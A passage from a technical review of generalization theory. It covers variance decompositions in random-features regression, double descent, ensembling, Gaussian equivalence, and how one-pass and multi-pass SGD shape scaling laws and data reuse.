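d'Ascoli and colleagues split the variance in three steps. They first measure how much the prediction varies with the label noise while everything else is fixed. They then average over the noise and measure how much the result varies with the layer. Finally, they average over the layer too and measure the variation that remains between sets of training inputs.

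D'Ascoli and colleagues applied this decomposition to ReLU features and a linear true function, with n, p and d growing in proportion. As the penalty goes to zero, the variance due to label noise and the variance due to initialisation diverge at p = n. The bias and the variance due to the inputs stay finite, and both are constant for p > n. D'Ascoli and colleagues concluded that double descent comes from label noise and initialisation. They derived their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations with d = 200 agreed closely.

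How much of the variance we attribute to initialisation depends on the order in which we average over the sources. Suppose the prediction at some input is the product of two independent random signs, one determined by the training data and the other by the layer. Its variance is 1. If we average over the layer first, the result is always 0, so the data seem to contribute nothing and we attribute all of the variance to the layer. If we average over the data first, we attribute all of it to the data. In general, the variance attributed to each source includes its interactions with all the sources we average over later.

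Lin and Dobriban calculated the splits for every order in the linear network. With their formulas, the total variance of 6.10 in the worked example splits as follows.

| Order | Label noise | Inputs | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, layer, inputs (d'Ascoli and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.21 | 4.99 |
| Noise, inputs, layer | 0.90 | 4.95 | 0.25 |
| Inputs, noise, layer | 0 | 5.85 | 0.25 |
| Layer, inputs, noise | 0 | 0.27 | 5.82 |

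The layer accounts for 82% of the variance in the first row and 4% in the second. Each row is calculated correctly, but none of them shows what causes the peak.

### The symmetric split

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, and Lin and Dobriban independently proposed splitting the variance using the analysis of variance, which gives a result that does not depend on the order in which the sources are considered. Statisticians have long used this method to separate the effects of several factors in an experiment.

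For two sources, let D be the training data, including the label noise, and W the random layer. Write f̂ for the prediction at a given input and m for its average over both sources. Then

f̂ = m + a(W) + b(D) + c(W, D),

where a(W) = E[f̂ | W] − m is the effect of the layer after averaging over data, b(D) = E[f̂ | D] − m is the effect of the data after averaging over layers, and c(W, D) is the rest. Because W and D are independent, so are a and b. The remainder c averages to zero over either source alone and is uncorrelated with both a and b. The variances therefore add up:

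Var(f̂) = V_W + V_D + V_WD,

V_W = Var(E[f̂ | W]), V_D = Var(E[f̂ | D]), V_WD = Var(f̂) − V_W − V_D.

Each term is then averaged over new inputs. The interaction term V_WD is the variance that the two sources produce together beyond what each produces alone. In the example with two random signs, V_W and V_D are both 0 and V_WD is 1. Adlam and Pennington prove that this is the only split that treats all sources alike and in which the variance explained by any group of sources equals the sum of the terms that involve only that group.

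The estimation variance V for a fixed layer, averaged over layers, is V_D + V_WD. V_W is instead part of the approximation error and the shrinkage bias.

Three sources give seven variance terms. Two of the formulas in Adlam and Pennington's definitions condition on the inputs and the noise, but should condition on the layer and the noise. The two terms in which label noise acts alone or only with the layer vanish in the limit. The same label error can push a prediction up or down depending on where its input lies, so its effect nearly cancels when we average over inputs. The next table gives the other five terms for the linear network with d = 2n, σ² = 0.1 and a vanishing penalty. Once we include the label noise, the rows add up to the test risk.

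| p/n | Bias | Layer | Inputs | Inputs and noise | Inputs and layer | All three | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 4.74 | 0.83 | 6.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 4.30 | 0.90 | 6.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

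At p = 2n = d, the layer only rotates the inputs, which does not affect the fit, so all terms that involve the layer are zero.

Only two terms diverge at p = n: the interaction of inputs and layer, and the interaction of all three sources. Adlam and Pennington prove this for nonlinear random features, and Lin and Dobriban for the linear network. The interaction of inputs and layer does not depend on σ², so the peak exists even without label noise, though noise makes it higher. The sequential splits give different results because they assign this large interaction to whichever of inputs and layer comes first.

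Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why the interaction is so large. For p < n, a likely reason is that the omitted signal acts as extra noise, causing errors that grow without limit as p approaches n. Each layer omits a different part of the signal, and the effect of that part on the fit depends on the training inputs. These errors cancel when averaged over training samples with the layer fixed, and largely cancel when averaged over layers with the training data fixed. Nearly all of their variance therefore comes from the interaction between layer and inputs, and little from either alone.

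A suitable ridge penalty removes most of the interaction between inputs and layer. In Lin and Dobriban's plots, the interaction dominates the variance at a penalty of 0.01 but is small at the best penalty, where the separate effects of inputs and layer make up much of the variance. In the worked example with p = 0.9n, the best penalty, λ = 1.3, reduces the interaction from 4.74 to 0.053 and the test risk from 6.5 to 0.94. The interaction is still the largest of the five variance terms in this example, but together they add up to only 0.13.

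### Averaging over layers

We can test the symmetric split by experiment. Averaging the predictions of K networks trained on the same data with independent layers divides V_W and V_WD by K and leaves the bias and V_D unchanged. Averaging fits to K independent training sets, all with the same layer, instead divides V_D and V_WD by K and leaves V_W unchanged. Since the peak is in V_WD, either kind of averaging should remove it.

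Adlam and Pennington confirmed both predictions in simulations with more than 16,000 training examples. In the linear network with p = 0.9n, averaging over many layers reduces the test risk from 6.5 to 0.68. Averaging over many training sets with a single layer reduces it to 0.65, which is the label noise plus that layer's approximation error.

For p < n, the formulas show that a large ensemble of unpenalised linear networks behaves like a single ridge fit to the original inputs, with effective ridge κ = d/p − 1. Its degrees of freedom are df1 = p and df2 = p²/d. The ridge formula then gives a test risk of

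[σ² + (1 − p/d)²] / (1 − p²/(nd)),

which stays finite at p = n. For p > n, the ensemble behaves like the minimum-norm fit to the original inputs, so its test risk no longer depends on p. In the worked example it is 0.70 for every p between n and 2n. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same flat curve for ReLU features.

Averaging networks also lowers the training error. Each network has df1 = p, so the ensemble does too, and the training error is the test risk times (1 − p/n)² for both a single network and the ensemble. At p = 0.5n, averaging reduces the test risk from 1.70 to 0.76 and the training error from 0.425 to 0.189. The training error falls even though all the networks use the same data, because networks with different layers make different errors on the training examples.

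Whether it is better to average two networks or to train one twice as wide depends on where the wider network lies relative to the threshold. At p = 0.5n, averaging two networks reduces the test risk from 1.70 to 1.23, whereas doubling p makes it infinite. At p = 0.9n, the average of two networks has a test risk of 3.59 and the wider network has 0.85. For ReLU features, d'Ascoli and colleagues found a similar region in which averaging does better because widening shifts the threshold. They also found that a very large ensemble with almost no penalty did better than a single network with the best penalty. The same is true of the linear network at p = 0.9n, where the ensemble has a test risk of 0.68 and the single network has 0.94.

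Adlam and Pennington show that when a fixed number of fits combines K_W layers with K_D training sets, the best ratio K_D/K_W is V_D/V_W. This ratio is 0.5 at p = 0.5n and 4.2 at p = 1.5n, so narrow networks gain more from extra layers and wide ones from extra data sets. The calculation assumes that independent training sets are available, but pooling them would usually work better than averaging separate fits. At p = 0.9n, pooling two sets gives a test risk of 1.18, compared with 3.58 for averaging the two fits.

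d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested averaging on networks with five layers. They kept ten principal components of each CIFAR-10 image, divided the ten classes into two groups and scaled the networks so that training hardly moved the weights. The error of an ensemble of 20 networks became roughly flat beyond the interpolation threshold, as in the random-features model. When the weights could move further, the ensemble's error instead had a dip around the threshold and then increased with width. The theory of frozen layers does not explain this increase, which d'Ascoli and colleagues tentatively attribute to the benefits of feature learning.

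### Nonlinear units in the proportional limit

Mei and Montanari derived the exact test risk of nonlinear random features when n, p and d grow in proportion. Their inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d. They split the true function into a linear part with variance F₁² and a nonlinear part with variance F², which they model as a random function with no preferred direction. The test risk tends to

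σ² + F² + F₁²𝓑 + (σ² + F²)𝓥,

where 𝓑 and 𝓥 depend on p/d, n/d, the penalty and the function g. The nonlinear part of the signal appears only in the sum σ² + F². It acts exactly like label noise, as in Rocks and Mehta's model, although the network's units are nonlinear. Making the network wider does not help as long as p stays proportional to d.

Mei and Montanari checked this with three problems in which σ² + F² = 0.5. In the first, the true function was x₁ and the labels were noisy. In the other two, the true functions were x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, and the labels had no noise. With n = 300 and d = 100, the simulated errors were very close in all three.

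The nonlinearity of the units matters in another way. For a standard normal u, one can write

g(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with u and has variance μ². For the ReLU, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ² is about 0.091. In this regime the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated with each other and with any linear function of the input, so each one behaves like independent noise in a feature. This noise makes the approximation error larger than in a noise-free layer. For ReLU units and a purely linear signal, the formula gives an approximation error of 45% of the signal variance at p = d, 23% at p = 2d and 4% at p = 10d. The training error tends to σ² plus this amount when n is much larger than p.

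The same noise also acts as a ridge penalty. When p is much larger than n, Mei and Montanari find that an additional penalty helps only if the signal-to-noise ratio F₁²/(σ² + F²) is below a critical value. Their expression for this value simplifies to μ₁²/μ², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU. (The paper's formal statement swaps the two cases, but its text is right.) Above the critical value, the implicit penalty already shrinks the fit at least as much as the best penalty would, so very wide networks that nearly interpolate have the lowest test risk. For p > n and a vanishing penalty, the bias and variance in their analysis both decrease as p grows, whereas in linear regression with isotropic features the bias rises beyond the threshold.

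### When n and p grow as powers of the input dimension

Learning nonlinear functions requires n and p to grow faster than d. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) lets each grow like a power of d, with inputs on the sphere as before. The approximation error then falls in steps as p grows. If p is much larger than d^k but much smaller than d^(k+1), the model can represent the best polynomial approximation of degree k to the true function, but nothing of higher degree.

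The steps match the number of coefficients to be learned. With d = 100, a linear function has 100 coefficients apart from the constant, the quadratic terms add about 5,000, and the cubic terms add about 170,000. Suppose the linear, quadratic and cubic parts of f* have variances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. As p grows, the approximation error stays near 0.5 until p is comparable to the number of quadratic terms, then falls to about 0.2 and stays there until p is comparable to the number of cubic terms.

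The excess risk also depends on n, and there are three regimes.

- If p is much smaller than n, the excess risk equals the approximation error. The estimation variance vanishes, and the training error is close to σ² + A. For a fixed layer, the shorthand "training error omits the variance" is therefore harmless here.
- If n is much smaller than p, the excess risk equals that of kernel ridge regression, the limit of infinitely many features. It falls in the same steps, but now as n grows. The unlearned part of the signal is shrinkage bias, because the model could represent it with more data. With a small penalty the training error is almost zero.
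- If n and p are comparable, the excess risk lies between these two limits, except for a peak at n = p that diverges as the penalty tends to zero.

Hu and colleagues summarise these results with the rule of thumb that the excess risk is roughly the larger of its values for unlimited data and for unlimited features. In the example with d = 100, the excess risk would be roughly 0.2 with either 30,000 features and a million examples or 30,000 examples and a million features. The training error includes this 0.2 in the first case but not in the second.

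The kernel limit can have its own peaks, near n = d^k/k!. All polynomial terms of degree k have the same eigenvalue, so when n is close to the number of these terms, the fit resembles isotropic regression at p = n. With d = 100, the peak for k = 2 would be near n = 5,000. Its height depends on the noise and on how strongly the higher-degree terms, which need more samples to learn, act as a ridge penalty.

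These steps arise because inputs on a sphere vary equally in all directions. Covariances whose eigenvalues decay gradually lead to power laws instead.

### Replacing nonlinear features by Gaussian ones

Many of these results rely on Gaussian equivalence, which replaces the outputs of the random layer and the signal with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. This leaves a linear model with Gaussian features to analyse. The replacement is not obviously valid, since all p outputs are functions of the same d inputs.

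Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) review what has been proved about Gaussian equivalence in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*. For ridge regression with squared test error, the equivalence holds in the proportional limit and also when n and p grow as other powers of d. In the proportional limit, it also holds for many other losses. In numerical studies, the Gaussian formulas have also been accurate for features from trained networks and for real data.

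Wen and colleagues then show that the equivalence can fail when n and p both grow like d². Their main example is a label that depends on the input only through one weighted sum u = vᵀx, where v has length 1. The Gaussian formulas give wrong errors if either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error.

We can see why when the label is (u² − 1)/√2 and u is standard normal. With about d² examples, the model starts to learn quadratic functions, so its predictions contain a multiple of the label plus a part that is nearly Gaussian. The label has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but it is positive only 32% of the time instead of 50%. Replacing the label with a standard normal variable leaves the average squared error unchanged, because that error depends only on means and covariances, but the misclassification rate depends on the whole distribution. If the quadratic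 part of the signal is spread evenly over many directions, it is approximately Gaussian, and the equivalence holds. In the proportional limit the problem does not arise, because the fit learns only the linear part, and u is already Gaussian.

In simulations with d = 50, Wen and colleagues compared a label of this kind, which depends on one weighted sum, with a label that had random coefficients and the same Gaussian approximation. They trained with squared error or hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, and tested with squared error or the misclassification rate. The Gaussian formulas were accurate for the label with random coefficients in all four combinations, but for the weighted-sum label only when training and testing both used squared error.

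They fix this by keeping most of the features Gaussian but adding a few non-Gaussian ones that depend on u. They prove that this model gives the correct training and test errors for a wide class of losses when n and p grow like d². Ridge regression scored by squared error doesn't need this correction.

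## Training time, data reuse and scaling laws

The training errors in the earlier sections were measured after fitting, on the same examples used for the fit. In one-pass training, which is common for large language models, developers can instead record the loss on each batch before the model learns from it. This running loss includes the estimation variance.

### Scoring before learning

One-pass stochastic gradient descent takes the examples in order. At step t, the current parameters β_{t−1} predict the label of example t, the squared error goes into the log, and the parameters then move:

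β_t = β_{t−1} + γ_t x_t(y_t − x_tᵀβ_{t−1}),

where γ_t is the step size. Since β_{t−1} depends only on the first t − 1 examples, example t is new to it. The expected logged error is therefore the test risk of β_{t−1}, with label noise, approximation error, bias and variance all included.

The simplest case has one feature that always equals 1 and a step size of 1/t, so β_t is the mean of the first t labels. Before the update, the expected squared error on label t is σ²(1 + 1/(t − 1)). The update multiplies the error by 1 − 1/t, the same factor as in the leave-one-out identity, so the expected squared error becomes σ²(1 − 1/t). Scoring the label after the update instead of before it therefore changes the sign of the variance term. At t = 100, the two values are 1.01σ² and 0.99σ².

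On a second pass, the first example is already part of the mean, so the expected loss on it is 0.99σ². The model hardly changes between the two passes, but the running loss drops by about 2σ²/n, which is the optimism of a one-parameter fit.

The running loss averaged over a whole pass overestimates the final model's test risk, because it includes the errors of the early, poorly trained parameters. In this example, the average is about 1.05σ² over the first hundred labels, while the final test risk is 1.01σ². Averaging only the most recent losses reduces this bias but gives a noisier estimate, because it uses fewer losses.

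In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) argue that overtraining is impossible when each example appears only once, since each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test risk. This prevents a systematic pull towards the peculiarities of one sample, but variance can remain. With a small constant step size γ, the parameters keep fluctuating around β*, and the excess risk of a well-specified model settles near γσ² Tr Σ/2.

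### Gradient descent on a fixed sample

Advani and Saxe also solved the opposite case, in which gradient descent uses the whole sample at every step. Take independent features with variance 1, a well-specified model and very small steps starting from β = 0. In each eigenvector of the sample covariance Σ̂, with eigenvalue s, the parameters move at their own speed. If the squared length of β* is spread evenly over the p directions, with b₀ = ‖β*‖²/p in each, the expected excess risk from one direction after time t is

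b₀e^(−2st) + (σ²/(ns))(1 − e^(−st))².

The first term is the part of the signal that the model has not yet learned, which decays during training, while the second is the noise that the model has fitted, which grows. The model learns directions with small eigenvalues most slowly, and these directions end up with the most noise.

The next table uses n = 200, p = 50 and ‖β*‖² = σ² = 1, for which the eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25.

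| Eigenvalue s | Error at the start | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 2.8 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2.25 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |

In the weakest direction, training forever is no better than not training at all, and stopping at the right time halves the error. The stopping time hardly matters in the strongest direction, as long as it is not too early. The best stopping time for a single direction is log(1 + nsb₀/σ²)/s, which grows only logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio. Advani and Saxe found roughly the same growth for the best stopping time shared by all directions.

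The training error falls throughout training, so it doesn't show when to stop. Each direction contributes a decaying term, (sb₀ + σ²/n)e^(−2st), on top of the σ²(1 − p/n) that least squares cannot fit. Advani and Saxe consider this a reasonable description of stochastic gradient descent too, if it revisits the examples many times with a small step size.

### The variance term that scaling laws lack

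A scaling law predicts how the test loss falls as developers enlarge the model and the data set. The usual form is

R(p, n) ≈ R₀ + c₁p^(−a₁) + c₂n^(−a₂),

where R₀ is the loss that no model can remove. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, cite two fits of this form to language models, with a₁ about 0.34 or 0.35 and a₂ about 0.28 or 0.37. They point out a conflict with statistical theory. The second term resembles approximation error and the third resembles bias, but there should also be a variance term that grows with p, like σ²p/n for least squares. Enlarging the model on a fixed amount of data should then eventually raise the loss, whereas the fitted law predicts that it always helps.

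To explain this, Lin and colleagues analyse a linear model with infinitely many Gaussian features. The i-th feature has variance i^(−a), with a > 1. The true function is linear, with random coefficients of equal variance. The model's inputs are p fixed random combinations of the features, called a sketch, and it learns one weight for each. This resembles the linear random-features network of the previous section, with inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Training makes one pass over n examples, with a step size that starts at γ and halves at regular intervals.

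For label noise of variance 1, they prove that the excess risk has three parts. Up to constants that depend only on a, and with n divided by log n throughout, these are

approximation error: p^(1−a),

bias: (nγ)^(1/a−1),

variance: min{p, (nγ)^(1/a)}/n.

The rate for the bias is exact when p is larger than a multiple of (nγ)^(1/a). For smaller models, the theorem only bounds the bias from above, by a multiple of the approximation error.

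These rates follow from counting the directions the model learns. After n steps of size γ, the error along a direction with variance s has shrunk to about e^(−nγs) times its initial value. The model has therefore learned the directions with s above 1/(nγ). Their number, k, is about (nγ)^(1/a), or p if p is smaller. The unlearned directions contain signal with total variance of about k^(1−a), and each learned direction adds about σ²/n to the variance term. Once p exceeds (nγ)^(1/a), a larger model does not increase the variance term, because the weights along the additional directions barely change in a single pass.

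For a = 2, n = 10,000 and γ = 1, the cap on the number of learned directions is 100. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Parameters p | Approximation error | Bias | Variance | Variance without the cap, p/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | at most 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Increasing the number of parameters 20-fold, from 50 to 1,000, only doubles the variance, and the approximation error falls by more than the variance rises.

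Lin and colleagues conclude that the variance is "of strict higher order" than the other errors, meaning that it becomes negligible beside them as p and n grow, and that it therefore disappears from the scaling law. Their own theorem does not support this in general. In the second row of the table, the variance equals the bias. For any p above the cap, the variance is

(nγ)^(1/a)/n = γ(nγ)^(1/a−1),

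which is γ times the bias. The ratio does not shrink as n grows unless γ does, and Lin and colleagues find that a constant γ is optimal. Dividing n by log n does not change the ratio either. The variance is negligible only if p is much smaller than the cap, where the approximation error p^(1−a) far exceeds p/n.

The theorem explains the form of the scaling law. For large models, the variance falls with the same power of n as the bias, so the fitted constant c₂ includes it, and varying p and n cannot separate it from the bias. Simulations agree with the predicted exponents. With a = 2, Lin and colleagues fitted a₁ = 1.07 and a₂ = 0.49, where the theory gives 1 and 0.5. With a = 1.5, they fitted 0.54 and 0.34, compared with predictions of 0.5 and 0.33. They used γ = 0.1, which makes the variance smaller relative to the bias than in the table.

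The statement about higher order is correct for one spectrum they study, whose eigenvalues are proportional to 1/(i log^a(i + 1)). The bias falls like 1/log^(a−1) n and the variance like 1/log^a n, so the ratio of variance to bias tends to zero, but only as slowly as 1/log n. Overfitting is benign for this same family of spectra.

The cap comes from the short training, not from the linear model. With the same variances i^(−2) and no sketch, the minimum-norm fit is tempered, and its variance stays close to σ² however large n is. One pass of gradient descent instead gives a variance of about 0.01σ² at n = 10,000. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute the clean scaling law to regularisation, which here comes from stopping after one pass.

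The variance also matters when dividing a computing budget between model and data. If the compute required is proportional to pn, the best p is about n^(1/a). For a = 2 and a budget of one million, this gives 100 parameters and 10,000 examples. At this allocation all three errors are about 0.01, so the variance is of the same order of magnitude as the other two.

### Easy and hard problems

The balance changes if the signal is concentrated differently. Suppose that the i-th direction contributes variance i^(−b) to the signal. Equal coefficients correspond to b = a. A larger b puts more of the signal into the strong directions and makes the problem easier. After the model has learned k directions, the excess risk of a large model is about

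k^(1−b) + k/n.

This sum is smallest for k of about n^(1/b), where both terms are of the same order.

In an easy problem, with b between a and a + 1, one pass with a constant step size γ learns too many directions. For a = 2, b = 2.5 and n = 10,000, it learns 100 directions, and the variance is 0.01, ten times the bias of 0.001. Reducing γ to about 0.16 leaves 40 learned directions and makes the bias and variance 0.004 each. Lin and colleagues show that tuning the step size this way restores a scaling law of the usual form.

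In a hard problem, with b < a, training learns too few directions in one pass, even with the largest stable step size. More steps would reduce the bias, but without new examples, training has to reuse the old ones.

### What repeated passes gain

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, study the same sketched model when training takes L steps and draws each example at random from a fixed sample of n. The number of learned directions becomes (Lγ)^(1/a), again limited by p, and the variance is

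min{p, (Lγ)^(1/a)}/n.

The numerator grows with the number of steps, while the denominator remains the number of distinct examples. The random order of the examples adds a fluctuation error, which vanishes as the step size tends to zero. In hard problems, this error is at most of the same order of magnitude as the other errors, provided L is at most about n^(a/b).

The next table uses a = 2, b = 1.5, n = 10,000 and enough parameters to make the approximation error negligible. It again drops constants and logarithms and sets γ = 1. The last column shows what the variance would be if every pass used new examples.

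| Passes | Directions learned | Bias | Variance | Sum | Variance with fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 | 0.001 |

Repeated examples reduce the bias as much as fresh ones would, but they raise the variance, which fresh examples would lower. After four passes, the difference in variance is small compared with the bias, so repeated examples are nearly as useful as fresh ones. After a hundred passes, the variance has grown tenfold, and the total error is higher than after one pass.

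The optimism of the final model also grows. For gradient descent with small steps, tr S is roughly the number of learned directions, so the optimism on the training inputs is about 2σ²k/n, which rises from 0.02 after one pass to 0.2 after a hundred. Even after one pass, scoring the model again on old examples gives a loss with this optimism. The running loss of the first pass avoids it only because each example is scored before the model updates on it.

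Lin, Wu and Bartlett prove that the excess risk of a large model falls like n^((1−b)/b) when training runs for the best number of steps, about n^(a/b). One pass achieves only n^((1−b)/a). For a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponents are −0.33 and −0.25, and their simulations gave values close to both. Repeated passes improve the exponent only when b < a. When b is between a and a + 1, one pass with a well-chosen step size achieves the same rate as repeated passes, since it can already learn as many directions as the data support.

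The 2024 paper suggested that a larger variance might explain why the simple scaling law broke down for language models trained with up to seven passes. In the linear model, this depends on the problem. Up to n^(a/b) steps, the variance stays within a constant factor of the bias and the law keeps its form, with L in place of n, but the law fails beyond that number of steps.

### How often a data set can be reused

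*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of repetition by an effective reuse rate. If K passes over n examples give the same test risk as one pass over n′ fresh examples, both with the best constant step size, the rate is n′/n. A rate of K means repeated examples are as good as new ones.

They first consider a well-specified model with fixed p in which every eigenvalue of Σ exceeds some positive bound. As n grows, the excess risk tends to one of two forms:

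σ²(Tr Σ/(4s_min)) log(Kn)/(Kn) if K is much smaller than log n,

σ²p/n if K is much larger than log n,

where s_min is the smallest eigenvalue. (Yan and colleagues define the loss with a factor of 1/2, so their expressions are half as large.) The second form is the classical variance of least squares. After many passes, the fit is close to the least-squares fit on the n examples, and further passes cannot remove the variance of that fit.

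The first form comes from a compromise over the constant step size γ. Over T = Kn steps, γ has to be about log T/(2s_min T) for the influence of the starting value to decay in the weakest direction. Substituting this into the excess risk γσ² Tr Σ/2 from above gives the first form. Repeated passes help at first because more steps allow a smaller step size, which lowers this excess risk.

The reuse rate is therefore about K for small K and levels off at

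(s̄/(4s_min)) log n,

where s̄ is the average eigenvalue. If the average is ten times the smallest, the limit is about 35 for a million examples and 52 for a billion. For a model of Zipf-distributed data, in which a few features are common and most are rare, the limit grows like a power of n.

An earlier empirical formula by Muennighoff and co-authors, which Yan and colleagues discuss, makes the rate depend on K alone:

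1 + R(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R)), with R ≈ 15.4.

The formula gives 3.7 for four passes and never exceeds 16.4, whatever the size of the data set. To test whether size matters, Yan and colleagues pretrained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. The number of passes at which the benefit levelled off rose in proportion to log n, so the formula leaves out an important variable, the size of the data set.

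The logarithms in these experiments and in the theorem may agree only by coincidence. Yan and colleagues note that the theorem's logarithm comes from the constant step size. With a suitably decaying step size, the reuse rate in the same linear model cannot exceed a multiple of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and this bound does not grow with n. The theorem also assumes that K grows no faster than n^0.1. If K is at most n^0.1 exactly, it can exceed log n only when n is above about 3 × 10¹⁵, so the second form applies only at extremely large n.

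Developers who run out of data can also add synthetic examples, but these introduce a different error. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) assume that a fraction q of the examples are synthetic, with labels from a linear function whose parameters differ from the true ones by δ. When real and synthetic examples are mixed at random, the excess risk on real data stays above a multiple of q²δᵀΣδ, however many examples there are. Training first on the synthetic examples and then on the real ones removes this lower bound. They also find that mixing may harm larger models more.

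When the training data are mixed, even the one-pass running loss is a misleading estimate of the risk on real data, because it estimates the risk on the mixture. If q = 0.1, δᵀΣδ = 1 and both sources have the same label noise, the parameters converge to β* + 0.1δ. The excess risk on real data is then 0.01, but the running loss levels off at 0.09 above the noise level.

### When random features limit a wide model

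So far in this section, the cap on variance has come from short training. Atanasov and colleagues describe a regime in which variance determines the scaling exponent even though the labels have no noise and there are far more features than examples. They study ridgeless regression on random linear features, with the same power laws a and b. For p > n and b below 2a + 1, the error has two parts of order

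n^(1−b) and n^(−min(b−1, a)) · n/(p − n).

The first part is the bias plus the variance due to the training inputs alone. The second part is the variance that involves the random layer, which the previous section separated from the rest.

If b ≤ a + 1, both parts contain the same power of n, and the second is smaller by a factor of about n/p until n becomes comparable to p. A wide model then behaves almost as if it had infinitely many features. If b > a + 1, the second part falls more slowly and becomes larger than the first when n is about p^(1/(b−a)). For a = 2, b = 4 and a million features, this happens at only 1,000 examples. The error falls like n^(−3) before that point and like n^(−1) after it. With 10,000 examples, a hundredth of the number of features, the layer causes nearly all of the error.

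The condition b > a + 1 means that β* has finite length, a common assumption in the theory of kernel methods. The joint scaling law for one-pass training does not cover this case, because Lin and colleagues prove matching bounds only for b < a + 1. Adding data reduces the error slowly in this regime, and averaging over independent layers, as in the previous section, is more effective.

Label noise can hide this effect. Without a ridge penalty, the noise adds a variance that does not fall with n and soon exceeds the variance due to the layer. The regime therefore matters mainly when the labels are nearly noiseless or the fit uses a suitable penalty.

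A poor scaling exponent can also come from the regularisation rather than the data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a "student" model on fresh inputs labelled with a "teacher" model's predictions. If the teacher is badly tuned and variance dominates its error, a student with a suitable penalty and number of features always has a better exponent than the teacher. If bias dominates, the student can improve the exponent only in some cases, and it can never do so if the teacher is optimally tuned.

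### Networks that learn features

In all these models, training changes only the weights on fixed features. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyzes a network in which training changes both layers. The network averages the outputs of m units, each multiplied by a second-layer weight. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, and each label depends on a single weighted sum of those entries, plus noise. Gradient descent uses all n examples at every step. The network has about md parameters, and the ratio n/(md) stays fixed as m grows. In the paper's main illustration the ratio is 0.3, so there are more than three parameters per example.

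If the second-layer weights start at a size that does not depend on m, training passes through three regimes.

| Training time t | Training error | Test error | Size of second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Of order 1 |
| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant, close to the training error | Grows, but stays well below √m |
| Of order m and longer | Falls to zero | Rises | Of order √m |

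In the first regime, the network learns the weighted sum that the label depends on. If the true function has the same form as one of the network's units, training and test error can both approach the label noise. Training error then nearly equals approximation error plus noise, and the variance is negligible, although the network has enough parameters to fit every label. In the third regime, the network fits the noise and loses the feature it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". Its test error ends near that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

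The size of the second-layer weights explains the delay. By a classical bound, such a network's correlation with pure noise is at most a constant times the average second-layer weight times √(d/n). Since n is proportional to md, the bound is of order 1/√m as long as the weights are of order 1. The network cannot fit the noise until the weights have grown to order √m, and they grow slowly. For a fixed ratio of examples to parameters, larger networks therefore start to overfit later.

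If the second-layer weights begin at order √m, the training and test errors are close only for times of order 1/m. After that, the training error falls while the test error stays flat, near or above that of the best linear predictor. If the initial weights exceed a threshold, the network interpolates at times of order 1, without a feature-learning phase.

Montanari and Urbani prove only part of this account. For bounded, smooth enough units and small initial weights, they show that the gap between test and training error is at most a multiple of (1 + t)²/√m, with high probability, so it is small when t is much less than m^(1/4). They also prove that the network follows the simpler equations of the first regime up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is only 10, while the predicted time of overfitting is of order 10,000.

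The predictions for later times, including the rise in test error and the loss of the feature, depend on an approximation. Montanari and Urbani treat the error on each example as a random function of the network's weights and replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They then use methods from statistical physics to derive equations for the training dynamics, which they study for large m partly analytically and partly numerically. The numerical solutions were not precise enough to determine how long the transition to overfitting lasts. Simulations of actual networks with d = 200, trained by stochastic gradient descent, followed the predicted curves closely.
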